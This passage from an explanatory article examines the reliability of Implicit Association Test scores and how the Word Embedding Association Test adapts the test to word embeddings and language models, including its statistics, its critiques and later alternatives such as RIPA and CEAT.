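| 0.15 | Weak bias | −0.21 to 0.51 |
| 0.35 | Moderate bias | 0.02 to 0.68 |
| 0.65 | Strong bias | 0.36 to 0.94 |

The interval excludes zero only for scores of about 0.35 or higher. A person whose score counts as "no bias" could have a moderate bias in either direction. These intervals are narrower than those from the retest formula, because resampling the responses from one sitting cannot capture how a person's score changes from day to day. Even so, the IAT did best of the six implicit tests that Cummins and Hussey compared. They report that Project Implicit changed its feedback after they released an early version of the paper, and they welcome the change.

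The test's developers agree that it should not be used to pick out individuals. Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek warn that using scores to identify likely discriminators risks "undesirably high rates of erroneous classifications". The test can still measure a group's average precisely. With 1,000 people and a standard deviation of 0.51, the 95 per cent margin of error on the average D is only about 0.03, because errors that push some scores up and others down largely cancel. A larger sample does not reduce errors that push everybody's score in the same direction.

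### The bias of crowds

Some psychologists conclude that IAT scores describe places better than people. In *The Bias of Crowds* (2017), Keith Payne, Heidi Vuletich and Kristjen Lundberg try to explain why one person's score changes a good deal from test to test, while regional averages stay much the same and are related to local racial disparities. They propose that a score mostly reflects which associations a person's surroundings have brought to mind at that moment. Passing influences differ from person to person, so averaging removes them and leaves the influence of conditions that people in a place share, such as segregation and inequality.

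In 2019, Payne, Vuletich and Jazmin Brown-Iannuzzi reported that White residents showed more pro-White bias on average in counties and states that had depended more on slavery before the Civil War. Lasting local conditions explain a link across about 150 years more easily than the private attitudes of current residents do.

Paul Connor and Ellen Evers replied in *The Bias of Individuals (in Crowds)* (2020) that measurement error explains the puzzle just as well. On their account, people have fairly stable biases, but the IAT measures them badly. Averaging many people's scores reduces the error, so regional figures look stable and predict well even if bias is a trait of individuals.

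Stable county averages do not show whether individual scores reflect lasting differences between people, as a made-up example illustrates. Suppose that individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 and that the true county averages have a standard deviation of 0.05. Where people live then accounts for only 1 per cent of the variance in their scores. But if 1,000 people in each county take the test, chance moves a county's average by only about 0.016, and about 91 per cent of the variance between the measured averages reflects true differences between counties. These figures are the same whether the other 99 per cent of the individual variance comes from passing influences, lasting personal differences or measurement error.

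Testing the same people many times would be more informative. If Connor and Evers are right, each person's average should settle at their own value and stay there when they move to another town. Payne and colleagues' view implies it would drift towards the new town's average. For now, a link between a county's scores and its history or policing is evidence about the county, but does not identify which residents discriminate.

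### Where is the neutral point?

Even a perfectly repeatable score would be hard to interpret. In a 2006 article, *Arbitrary Metrics in Psychology*, Hart Blanton and James Jaccard called a scale arbitrary if nobody knows where a given score places a person on the trait behind it, or how much of the trait one unit represents. Blood pressure readings are not arbitrary in this sense. Researchers have followed people with different readings and counted their strokes and heart attacks, so a doctor can estimate a patient's risk from a reading.

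A D of zero means that a person was equally fast in both combinations, but that person may still have a racial preference or treat Black and White people differently. Familiarity with the names, or extra caution in one combination, could shift the neutral point away from zero. If people with a D of 0.4 treated both groups equally, then 0.4 would be the neutral score for that behaviour, and many visitors whom the website had described as biased would score below it. Correlations cannot rule this out, because they stay the same when every score shifts by the same amount.

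*The IAT Is Dead, Long Live the IAT* (Jost, 2019) defends the test but accepts as largely valid the criticism that there is no clear cut-off between biased and unbiased scores. *Strong Claims and Weak Evidence* (Blanton, Jaccard and colleagues, 2009) reassesses whether scores predict behaviour and finds the evidence too weak to support the strong claims made for the test.

To find the neutral point, researchers would have to observe how the same person treats both groups. But 1,845 of the 2,240 correlations that Kurdi and colleagues collected involved behaviour towards only one group. As Oswald and colleagues point out, a person who is unfriendly to a Black stranger may be unfriendly to everybody, which is not discrimination. So those 1,845 correlations can show whether people with higher scores tend to treat a group worse, but not the score at which unequal treatment begins.

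Cohen's benchmarks don't show how people with a given IAT score behave. Interpreting any standardised bias score requires outside evidence of what a given value corresponds to, such as how often people with that score turn down equally qualified applicants from one group. For word embeddings, the evidence would have to come from the output of the software that uses them.

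## How was the test carried over to word embeddings?

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) adapted the IAT from people to text in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They took word lists that psychologists had used in IATs and looked up each word in a word embedding, a table that gives every word a list of numbers learned from the words that appear near it in text. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) replaces the IAT's response times with a measure of how similar two words' numbers are.

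### Words as lists of numbers

Words that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2025) illustrates this with "ongchoi", a word few English speakers know. Someone who reads that ongchoi is delicious sautéed with garlic and superb over rice will guess that it is a leafy vegetable, because spinach and chard appear in similar sentences.

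The simplest way to turn this idea into numbers is to count neighbours. A program goes through a large collection of text, called a corpus, and counts how often each word occurs within a few words of every other. Jurafsky and Martin give these counts from Wikipedia:

| | computer | data | result | pie | sugar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 2 | 8 | 9 | 442 | 25 |
| strawberry | 0 | 0 | 1 | 60 | 19 |
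| digital | 1,670 | 1,683 | 85 | 5 | 4 |
| information | 3,325 | 3,982 | 378 | 5 | 13 |

Each row is a vector, an ordered list of numbers. A full row would have an entry for every word in the vocabulary, and most entries would be zero.

Embedding programs compress these long rows into short ones. Caliskan and colleagues used GloVe, which had given each word a vector of 300 numbers. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues, 2019) explains that GloVe adjusts these numbers until they roughly reproduce the table of counts. It multiplies a word's vector by a second vector for the neighbouring word, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The total, plus a constant for each of the two words, should be close to the logarithm of how often they occur together. In a blog post about the study, Bryson (2017) wrote that "compression gives you generalisation".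 Three hundred numbers cannot store every count exactly, so words with similar neighbours end up with similar vectors even if they seldom appear side by side.

### Cosine similarity

A vector can be pictured as an arrow, and the cosine similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

cos(x, y) = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₙyₙ) / (length of x × length of y)

The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For the five counts in the table, cherry and strawberry have a cosine of 0.97, while cherry and digital have one of 0.02. "Cherry" occurs near "pie" seven times as often as "strawberry" does, but this hardly affects their cosine, because dividing by the lengths leaves only the relative sizes of the counts within each vector.

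Caliskan and colleagues acknowledge that these cosine similarities have no intuitive interpretation. Nobody can tell whether a cosine of 0.3 between "rose" and "happy" is high without looking at other cosines. Cohen recommended dividing by a standard deviation for scales like this.

### From response times to cosines

The WEAT keeps the IAT's word lists and replaces almost everything else.

| Part of the test | IAT | WEAT |
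|---|---|---|
| Target words | Names of two groups, such as flowers and insects | The same |
| Attribute words | Two contrasting sets, such as pleasant and unpleasant words | The same |
| Sign of a strong association | Fast key presses | High cosine similarity |
| Source of the separate scores | People | Target words |
| Spread used for the group's effect size | Differences among people | Differences among target words |

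Call the two sets of target words X and Y, and the two sets of attribute words A and B. The calculation starts with the differential association of a single target word w:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

If "rose" had an average cosine of 0.30 with the pleasant words and 0.20 with the unpleasant ones, its differential association would be 0.10. The test statistic adds up these values for each set of target words and takes the difference:

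s(X, Y, A, B) = sum of s(x, A, B) over X − sum of s(y, A, B) over Y

To get a p-value, the researchers run a permutation test that covers every possible division of the target words into two equal sets:

p = share of all divisions (Xᵢ, Yᵢ) for which s(Xᵢ, Yᵢ, A, B) > s(X, Y, A, B)

(The paper's prose describes a shuffle of the attribute words and also counts ties, but its formula shuffles the target words and does not.) The effect size is

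effect size = [mean of s(x, A, B) over X − mean of s(y, A, B) over Y] / standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over all words in X and Y

The divisor is the standard deviation of the association scores across all the target words, so the result is not Cohen's d, although the paper labels it d. When the two sets of target words are the same size, the result cannot exceed 2.

### A toy case

Suppose X consists of two flowers with differential associations of 0.10 and 0.06, and Y of two insects with 0.02 and −0.02. The averages are 0.08 and 0, so the raw gap is 0.08. The four values together have a mean of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.045, so the effect size is 0.08/0.045, or about 1.8.

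If every association were ten times smaller (0.010, 0.006, 0.002 and −0.002), the flowers would be barely closer to the pleasant words than the insects are. But the effect size would still be 1.8, because the gap and the standard deviation would both shrink tenfold. Caliskan and colleagues call the effect size a normalised measure of how separated the two sets of associations are. It measures how cleanly the flowers and insects separate, but not how far apart they are in cosine similarity.

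An effect size of 1.8 may not be statistically significant either. Four words can be split into two equal sets in only six ways, so p cannot fall below one sixth if ties count. With eight words in each set, as in several of the paper's tests, there are 12,870 possible splits, and p can be far smaller.

The original formula does not specify whether to divide by n or n − 1 when calculating the standard deviation. Brunet and colleagues use n − 1, which would lower the toy result from 1.8 to 1.55. With sixteen target words, the choice changes the effect size by only about 3 per cent.

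### The results

Caliskan and colleagues downloaded GloVe vectors that GloVe's developers had trained on Common Crawl, a collection of web pages with about 840 billion words. Using pretrained vectors kept them from tuning the embedding to get a result, and it meant that they were testing a component that other people were building into real software. They chose IATs that dealt with attitudes common in society and for which they could find lists of words rather than pictures. They then repeated the tests with word2vec, another embedding program, using vectors trained on about 100 billion words of Google News.

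| Target words | Attribute words | Human IAT: d (participants) | WEAT with GloVe | WEAT with word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.35 (32) | 1.50 | 1.54 |
| Instruments, weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.66 (32) | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| European American, African American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.17 (26) | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| Names from a hiring study | Pleasant, unpleasant (25 words each) | none | 1.50 | 1.24 |
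| Names from a hiring study | Pleasant, unpleasant (8 words each) | none | 1.28 | 0.72 |
| Male, female names | Career, family | 0.72 (39,000) | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Maths, arts | Male, female terms | 0.82 (28,000) | 1.06 | 0.97 |
| Science, arts | Male, female terms | 1.47 (91) | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Mental, physical disease | Temporary, permanent | 1.01 (135) | 1.38 | 1.30 |
| Young, old people's names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.42 (43,000) | 1.21 | −0.08 |

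A positive value means that the first target set is associated with the first attribute set. With GloVe, all ten results were in the expected direction, and the largest p-value was 0.018. With word2vec, nine of the ten were significant, and the test of young and old people's names showed no effect. Caliskan and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the smaller corpus, in which many of the names are rare and their vectors therefore noisy. They describe the nine significant effects as large, though 0.58 and 0.72 are below Cohen's threshold of 0.8 for a large effect.

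Some of the African American names from the 1998 IAT hardly occurred in Common Crawl, so the researchers dropped them, along with an equal number of European American names chosen at random. That left 32 of the 50 names in each set.

In the hiring study in the table, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 résumés to employers and varied only the applicants' names. Applicants with European American names were 50 per cent more likely to get an interview. Using the WEAT, Caliskan and colleagues found that the same names differ in how strongly they are associated with pleasant words in web text. They see this as further evidence that implicit bias contributed to the employers' choices. The evidence is indirect, because web pages show how people write about those names, not what the employers were thinking.

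The effect size also depends on the training text. Brunet and colleagues trained GloVe on twenty years of *New York Times* articles and got an average of 1.14 for science and arts and 1.32 for instruments and weapons. On Simple English Wikipedia, a much smaller corpus, the averages were 0.96 and 0.11. Training involves chance, so the results also varied between runs on the same text. For instruments and weapons on Wikipedia, the standard deviation was 0.21.

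The same team worked out which newspaper articles contributed most to the link between science and men. Most were about male engineers and scientists, and several were obituaries. An article on the pay and recognition gap in astronomy was among those that weakened the link most. Some of the most influential articles contained none of the test's science or arts words, only synonyms, so counting how often "physics" appears near "he" would have missed them.

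### Words, not people

Caliskan and colleagues warn against comparing their effect sizes with the IAT's, because the "subjects" in their experiments "are words, not people". For flowers and insects, the human value of 1.35 is an average effect relative to the variation among 32 students, while the WEAT value of 1.50 is the gap between flower names and insect names relative to the variation among all 50 names. An embedding gives something like an average over everyone whose writing is in the corpus. Those writers are not a sample of any particular population, and the average doesn't show how much they differ from one another.

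A p-value also means something different in the two tests. In an IAT study, a small p-value is evidence that the average effect is not zero among people like the participants. In a WEAT, it means that randomly dividing the same target words into two groups would rarely produce so large a difference in association. It doesn't measure how many writers share the association.

The table supports the paper's warning against comparing the two sets of effect sizes. Across the eight topics with both a human value and a GloVe value, the correlation between the two is about −0.14, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few topics. Careers and family had the smallest effect in people and the largest in the embedding. Yet the paper also encourages the comparison by printing both sets of numbers under the letter d, listing Cohen's benchmarks, and describing the "substantive significance" of both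 as uniformly high. As the toy case shows, a WEAT effect size can be high even when the associations are tiny.

The two tests agree on direction in all eight topics, which Caliskan and colleagues say lends credence to the IAT. The agreement is good evidence that the associations are not just a by-product of pressing keys. But an embedding has no private attitudes, so the agreement fits equally well with the view that the IAT measures associations common in a culture, whether or not the test-taker endorses them. Caliskan and colleagues also suggest that people may absorb some prejudices just by learning a language, and that this explanation should be ruled out before anyone proposes a more complicated one.

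Checking whether embeddings and the IAT show the same pattern across many groups is a more demanding test than checking whether their biases point in the same direction. According to the review *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases*, Benedek Kurdi and colleagues measured how strongly online text linked 20 social categories, such as Christians, Muslims and the unemployed, with warmth and with competence. A well-known theory of stereotypes predicts that warmth and competence are unrelated or opposed, but they rose together in both the embedding and IAT scores.

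It is less clear whether the WEAT measures implicit bias in particular. Bhatia and Walasek (2023) call it the dominant way of predicting implicit attitudes from text, but note that there is little research on how to predict them accurately. In *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?*, Wang, Xue and IAT co-inventor Anthony Greenwald (2019) argue that the WEAT mixes implicit bias with the explicit kind that people state openly. They tried to separate the two by scoring how positive or negative sentences were. On English Wikipedia and Twitter, sentences that named the groups directly favoured African Americans, while sentences with typical names of group members favoured European Americans. This resembles the gap between questionnaire and IAT results. But a sentence about somebody called Latonya is as deliberate as one about African Americans, so it is an assumption that its tone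 reflects implicit bias.

### Checks against jobs and names

For gender, Caliskan and colleagues could compare the embedding with official statistics. They used a companion method, the Word Embedding Factual Association Test (WEFAT), which gives each word its own standardised score:

score of w = [mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B] / standard deviation of cos(w, x) over all words in A and B

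Here A is a set of eight female terms, such as "woman" and "she", and B is a set of eight male terms. The score resembles one person's D because its divisor is the spread of that word's own similarities.

The researchers calculated this measure for 50 occupations and found a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation in the United States in 2015. For 50 names used by both men and women, such as Taylor and Jesse, the correlation with the percentage of people with each name who were women in the 1990 census was 0.84. The embedding had vectors only for single words, so the researchers shortened "chemical engineer" to "engineer". Because some names, such as Will, are also ordinary words, they removed the fifth of the names whose vectors were least similar to those of other names.

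These are the paper's strongest results, because they compare the associations with data from outside the text. The race tests can't be checked this way, since there are no official statistics on the pleasantness of groups of people. The paper uses "bias" in the broad machine-learning sense of any prior information, so a link between "nurse" and women counts as bias even where it matches the facts. It reserves "stereotyped" for biases that come from aspects of culture known to lead to harmful behaviour.

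Even for occupations, the embedding's associations may match people's beliefs more closely than the facts. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018), in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, found a weaker but still clear link between Google News vectors and women's share of occupations, with a correlation of about 0.71. In a 2017 preprint of the same study, they also had online workers rate how stereotypically male or female each occupation was. When they predicted the embedding's associations from both the ratings and the actual shares, only the ratings were a significant predictor.

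Garg and colleagues also applied their method to American texts from each decade between 1910 and 1990. They found that the average link between occupations and men weakened from the 1950s to the 1990s as more women took up those jobs. They measured a raw gap in distance instead of a standardised one, and a given gap corresponded to roughly the same share of women in an occupation in every decade, though the fit was loose in some. In the preprint's example, a gap of −0.05 meant that about 12 per cent of an occupation's workers were women.

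Comparing an association with job statistics can show what it corresponds to in society, but not what software does with it. Caliskan and colleagues give one example from translation software. Turkish uses the same pronoun for men and women, and Google Translate turned two Turkish sentences with that pronoun into "He is a doctor" and "She is a nurse". The result was the same for Finnish, Estonian, Hungarian and Persian. A stereotype can therefore reach users, but they did not test whether occupations with higher scores get a stereotyped pronoun more often.

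## Is the embedding effect size a sound measure of bias?

Many later users of the WEAT treat its effect size as a measure of how biased an embedding is. The documentation of *FairLangProc* (2025), a software package for fairness testing, describes a large effect size as a sign of strong bias. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) also equates larger effect sizes with a more biased embedding. Critics object that the effect size doesn't show how large the associations are, changes with the choice of words, is based on very few words, and may not predict the behavior of software that uses the embedding.

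### The missing magnitude

Shrinking every association tenfold leaves the effect size unchanged, as the toy case with flowers and insects showed. *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) sets out two formal requirements for a bias score. A score is "comparable" if its highest and lowest possible values don't depend on the attribute words or the embedding. It is "trustworthy" if it equals zero only when every target word is equally similar to both sets of attribute words.

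The differential association of a single word is trustworthy but not comparable. Its maximum is the distance between the averages of the two sets of attribute vectors, once each vector is scaled to length one. This distance varies between models, so an association of 0.10 could be close to the maximum in one model and far below it in another.

Effect sizes can be compared because they always lie between −2 and 2, but they are not trustworthy. Suppose two stereotypically male job titles have associations of 0.10 and 0.02 with male terms, and so do two stereotypically female ones. All four titles lean towards men, yet the effect size is zero because the two averages are equal. If all four associations were 0.10, the formula would divide zero by zero. This objection is limited, since the WEAT tests only whether two sets of words differ from each other. The individual associations show whether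 jobs in general lean towards men.

A more serious problem is that effect sizes are not comparable across embeddings, even though they all fall between −2 and 2. An embedding with a larger raw gap can have a smaller effect size. If the flowers in the toy case instead had associations of 0.10 and 0.02 and the insects 0.01 and −0.07, the raw gap would grow from 0.08 to 0.09, but the effect size would fall from 1.8 to 1.5 because the words within each set would differ more.

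Schröder and colleagues found a similar reversal in DistilBERT, a small language model. Stereotypically male and female job titles were clearly separate in a short list and not quite separate in a longer one, yet the longer list had the higher effect size. They concluded that the WEAT can help confirm that a bias exists but cannot quantify it, although a large difference between two effect sizes may still be informative. Reporting the raw gap as well would show how large the difference is within one embedding, but it would not make different models comparable, because the same raw gap can mean different things in each.

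Comparing models is also difficult because in some models nearly all vectors point in almost the same direction. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (Ono, Ross and Saiki, 2026) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.997 between randomly chosen vectors in the language model GPT-2, compared with 0.192 in a GloVe embedding. When almost every cosine is close to 1, the differences between them are tiny, but the effect size can still be large.

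To correct for this, Ono and colleagues subtracted the average vector from every vector and rescaled the space so that the vectors varied equally in all directions. They estimated the correction for each model from 100,000 sample vectors, then ran the ten original WEATs on seven models, including GloVe and word2vec. More than 30 per cent of the 70 results gained or lost statistical significance, and some effect sizes rose while others fell. In the models with the most lopsided vectors, the correction also improved scores on standard tests of word similarity. This is a reason to prefer the corrected results, but it doesn't prove them right, because nobody has an independent measure of the true bias.

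### Choosing the words

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, showed how an analyst could get almost any result by picking the attribute words. They compared "door" with "curtain", two words unrelated to gender.

| Attribute words | Test statistic | Effect size | p | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| masculine, feminine | 0.021 | 2.0 | 0.0 | "Door" is more male |
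| girlish, boyish | −0.042 | −2.0 | 0.5 | Inconclusive |
| woman, man | 0.071 | 2.0 | 0.0 | "Door" is more female |

The effect sizes and p-values in this table look more alarming than they are because each set has only one target word. The gap between the two words' associations is then always twice their standard deviation, so the effect size has to be 2 or −2. There are only two ways to divide two words between the sets. The original formula counts only divisions with a larger test statistic than the observed one, so p is 0 when the observed statistic is positive and 0.5 when it is negative. If ties counted, p could never fall below 0.5. In the "inconclusive" row, "door" comes out as less girlish than "curtain", which agrees with the first row. Listing "boyish" first would have changed p from 0.5 to 0. The original WEATs avoid these extremes by using at least six target words in each set.

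But the change of direction between the first and last rows is a problem, because "masculine" and "man" both seem reasonable choices. Longer lists average out some of these differences, but an analyst who tries enough lists may still find one that gives the desired result. Caliskan and colleagues limited this freedom by using lists that psychologists had already published.

Other researchers have found the same sensitivity with less contrived words. *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures* (Du, Fang and Nguyen, 2021) cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which capitalising a word or using a different gender pair, such as "father" and "mother", could change the size and even the direction of a bias score. It also cites Antoniak and Mimno, who examined 178 gender pairs from earlier studies and found that the choice of pair could greatly affect the result.

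Translating a word list can also cause problems. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, found that almost all the nouns for maths, science and the arts in the Spanish WEAT were grammatically feminine. Words of the same grammatical gender tend to have similar vectors, which made the results misleading. The team replaced many of the nouns with adjectives that have both a masculine and a feminine form.

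Word frequency is another source of error. In word2vec and GloVe, a vector's length depends on how common the word is, and cosine similarity divides by that length. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that a word equally associated with two attribute words can therefore appear biased if one of them is more common. They expect this to matter little for pairs such as "man" and "woman", which are about equally frequent, but it could matter for pleasant and unpleasant words. The error cancels out of the effect size only if both sets of target words are, on average, equally similar to the attribute words.

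### An alternative without the standard deviation

Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed replacing the WEAT with the relational inner product association (RIPA). The analyst takes pairs such as "man" and "woman", subtracts one vector from the other in each pair, and finds the main direction that these differences share. A word's score is how far its vector extends in that direction:

RIPA of w = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + wₙbₙ

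Here b is the shared direction, scaled to length one. The score keeps the magnitude because the formula does not divide by the length of the word's vector or by the spread of other words' scores. For word2vec, if there is a single pair of words, x and y, and the embedding reproduces the training text's statistics exactly, the score is proportional to log[p(w|x)/p(w|y)], which compares how likely w is to appear near x and near y.

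The researchers could therefore compare the gender association in an embedding with the one in the Wikipedia text it was trained on. For 200 randomly chosen neutral words, the average strength was 0.125 in the text and 0.119 in the embedding, so training had barely changed it. For 68 stereotyped words, the average rose from 0.253 to 0.450, a kind of amplification that the WEAT effect size cannot show. "Nurse", for example, went from −0.190 to −1.047, where negative values mean an association with women.

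RIPA has its own limits. *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023) points out that RIPA needs paired words, and "lucky" and "poison" have no obvious partners. RIPA also has no significance test. Ethayarajh and colleagues left one out deliberately, because whether an association arose by chance depends on how often the words occur together in the text, which the vectors do not record.

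The alternatives also do not always agree with one another. Du and colleagues compared RIPA with a plain difference in cosines and with a count of how many of a word's 100 nearest neighbours lean towards men or women. The three methods gave words broadly similar scores, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.92. But for most individual words, they agreed poorly about which gender pairs made the word look more male.

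### A few dozen words

The ten original WEATs use between 6 and 32 target words in each set. With so few words, chance alone can produce an effect size above 0.8, Cohen's benchmark for a large effect. If 16 associations drawn at random from one normal distribution are split into two sets of eight, the effect size exceeds 0.8 in either direction about one time in eight. With 25 words in each set, this happens about one time in 250.

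In *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023) argue that the WEAT creates false confidence. They simulated cosine similarities with no bias and picked out an unusual sample with an effect size of 1.27 and a low p-value. When they compared the individual similarities instead of averages, the two groups of target words differed only slightly on one attribute set and not significantly on the other.

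With eight words in each set, chance produces an effect size at least as far from zero as the one in this example about once in 120 samples. Any significance test gives occasional false alarms, so the example does not show that the permutation test is too lenient. The paper's criticism of the effect size itself is stronger. The divisor is the standard deviation of averages, which vary less than the individual similarities being averaged.

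As a result, the effect size depends on the length of the attribute lists. Suppose individual similarities vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.08, as in the simulation, and the true raw gap is 0.02. The effect size would be about 0.49 with 8 attribute words in each set and about 0.81 with 25. The association is no stronger in the second case, but averaging over more words removes more of the noise. This may partly explain why Caliskan and colleagues found a larger effect size for the names from the hiring study with 25 attribute words in each set than with 8, in both GloVe and word2vec, though the lists also contained different words.

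Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak recommend a Bayesian model, which starts from a rough prior expectation and updates it with every individual similarity. For each word, such as "muslim" or "priest", the model estimates the average distance to its own stereotypes, to stereotypes about other groups, to ordinary descriptions of people, and to neutral words, with a range of plausible values for each. The last two sets are controls, since a stereotype may be close to "muslim" only because it describes people. For "priest", the nearest words were ordinary human attributes. Using short lists for religion, gender and race, they found wide ranges and usually no strong evidence of systematic bias. Most of those lists come from research on a different bias score, so their findings do not overturn the ten original WEAT results.

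Some evidence supports using short lists. Du and colleagues trained 32 embeddings for each combination of text and program, changing only the random starting point, and found that most words' gender scores were reasonably stable. The scores were also consistent across the words within the WEAT's own lists for topics such as maths and family. But the review *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) reports that bias scores varied much more between training runs for BERT, a language model that gives a word a different vector in each sentence.

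A test with a short word list is least informative when it finds no effect. Caliskan and colleagues found no effect for young and old people's names in word2vec, but they had only eight names in each set. With so few names, the 95 per cent margin of error on the effect size is about 1 in either direction, so the result is compatible with no bias or with a large one. Schröder and colleagues point out that the WEAT can confirm that a stereotype exists in an embedding but cannot prove that it does not.

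### From vectors to software

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trained hundreds of models on two tasks to test whether the effect size predicts biased output. One task was coreference resolution, which means working out which noun a pronoun refers to. In "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed", "he" is the physician. The other task was detecting hate speech on Twitter, in English and Spanish.

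For each experiment, they trained an embedding with word2vec or the similar program fastText, calculated its WEAT effect size, and built the task software on it. They measured bias in the software as a gap in accuracy, for instance between sentences that fit a job stereotype and sentences that contradict it. They then repeated the measurements with more and less biased embeddings, which they made either by removing stereotyped or counter-stereotyped sentences from the training text or by moving word vectors closer together or further apart after training.

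If the effect size were a good general predictor, it would have risen and fallen with the gap in accuracy. In coreference resolution, the correlation was moderate and positive with word2vec but not significant with fastText. English hate speech detection showed no overall relationship. One measure of accuracy, the share of hate speech that the program caught, had a moderate positive correlation with the effect size when the team moved the vectors and a moderate negative one when they changed the text. For gender bias in Spanish, no condition gave a positive correlation. The team advised developers to test applications directly.

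Many of these comparisons were between measures of different biases. For example, one WEAT compared maths with the arts, while the coreference test was about jobs. In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) repeated the English experiments with 45 embeddings and took the WEAT words from the task data. The table shows the range of rank correlations between the WEAT effect size and the gap in accuracy.

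| Task and type of bias | Words taken from the task | Original WEAT words |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference, gender | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| Hate speech, gender | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Hate speech, race | −0.23 to 0.24 | −0.17 to 0.08 |

Matching the words made a large difference for coreference and almost none for hate speech. Katô and Miyao suggest this is because a coreference program links a job directly to a pronoun, whereas a hateful word does not always make a tweet hateful. The high correlations came from embeddings that the researchers had altered using an expanded version of the same job and gender words. They show that changing those associations changes the software's behaviour, but are weaker evidence that the effect size can pick out the more biased of two ordinary embeddings. The coreference software still had an accuracy gap of around 0.1 when it used an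 embedding with an effect size of zero, so a developer who relied on the WEAT could miss a bias.

Research on newer language models has not settled the question. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) used the same measure before and after adapting models to a task and found that bias can carry over. By contrast, *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) reported the negative finding in its title and warned that a model's internal bias score can change while its behaviour stays the same.

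Caliskan herself has revised the method. In *RPAM*, Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026) acknowledge that earlier research found only a weak relationship between internal measures and real-world associations. Their new measure replaces cosines with the probability that a model continues a prompt with a particular word. It correlated at 0.73 with the pleasantness ratings that the chat model Mistral-7B-Instruct gave to 399 words. Most of the words had nothing to do with social groups, so it is still unclear whether the measure predicts discrimination.

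### Testing a stated association

The objections are weaker when the question is about the text the embedding was trained on. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues reject the WEAT as a measure of bias in models but still consider it a good descriptive tool for social scientists who study human writing. A historian might ask whether newspapers of a given period associated women's names with family more than they did men's names. If the historian fixes the hypothesis and the word lists before looking at the vectors, a small p-value is good evidence that the names differ in this way. Repeating the test with other suitable words and another embedding program would show whether the result depends on those choices.

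*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a study of AI in recruitment, uses the WEAT in a similarly modest role. The researchers compared 20 job adverts with stereotypically male "agentic" content and 20 with stereotypically female "communal" content in two current embedding models. The effect sizes ranged from 1.01 to 1.45, in the expected direction. The main experiments used separate chat models, so the researchers treated this result as indirect support and did not claim that the associations caused the chat models' behaviour.

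## How is the measure used on language models that give answers?

People who use a chatbot see its answers, not its word vectors, and outside researchers can't see the vectors of many commercial models either. Researchers have therefore adapted the association test to use answers instead. Some also measure the prices and salaries a model suggests, where the raw gap is in dollars.

### Vectors that change with the sentence

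BERT and similar models give a word a different vector in each sentence. In *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, May, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested such models by putting the WEAT's words into bland sentences such as "This is Katie" and calculating the effect size from the vectors of whole sentences. This Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) gave erratic results. The effect size for the association of men's and women's names with careers and family was 1.74 with GloVe and 0.08 with BERT. BERT's p-value was about 0.00001 for gender with maths and the arts but 0.14 for gender with science and the arts, although the two tests measure nearly the same association. In *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, Tan and Celis (2019) used the vector of the name inside the sentence instead of the whole sentence's vector. In one version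 of BERT, this changed the effect size for names and careers from −0.74 to 0.67.

In 2021 Wei Guo and Aylin Caliskan proposed the Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT), which samples many contexts. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) describes the procedure. A program picks a random Reddit sentence for each word, takes the word's vector from it, calculates a WEAT effect size, and repeats this 10,000 times. A random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect varies from context to context, then pools the results:

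combined effect size = (v₁ES₁ + v₂ES₂ + … + vₙESₙ) / (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ)

Each ES is one sample's effect size. According to *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022), its weight v is 1 divided by the sum of that sample's variance and the variance between samples. The Chicago fares study uses the same kind of weighting. Pooling makes the result less dependent on any one sentence, but the average can be near zero even when samples have strong associations in opposite directions.

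There is some evidence that the effect size responds to what a model has learned. In *Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes*, Lutz, Strohmaier and colleagues (2024) trained copies of BERT on Wikipedia sentences that they had edited to fit or contradict gender stereotypes. The effect size for the association of gender with science and the arts averaged 0.93 in the copies trained on stereotypical sentences and −0.75 in those trained on sentences that contradicted the stereotypes. This was a favourable case for the measure, because the edited sentences contained many of the test's own words.

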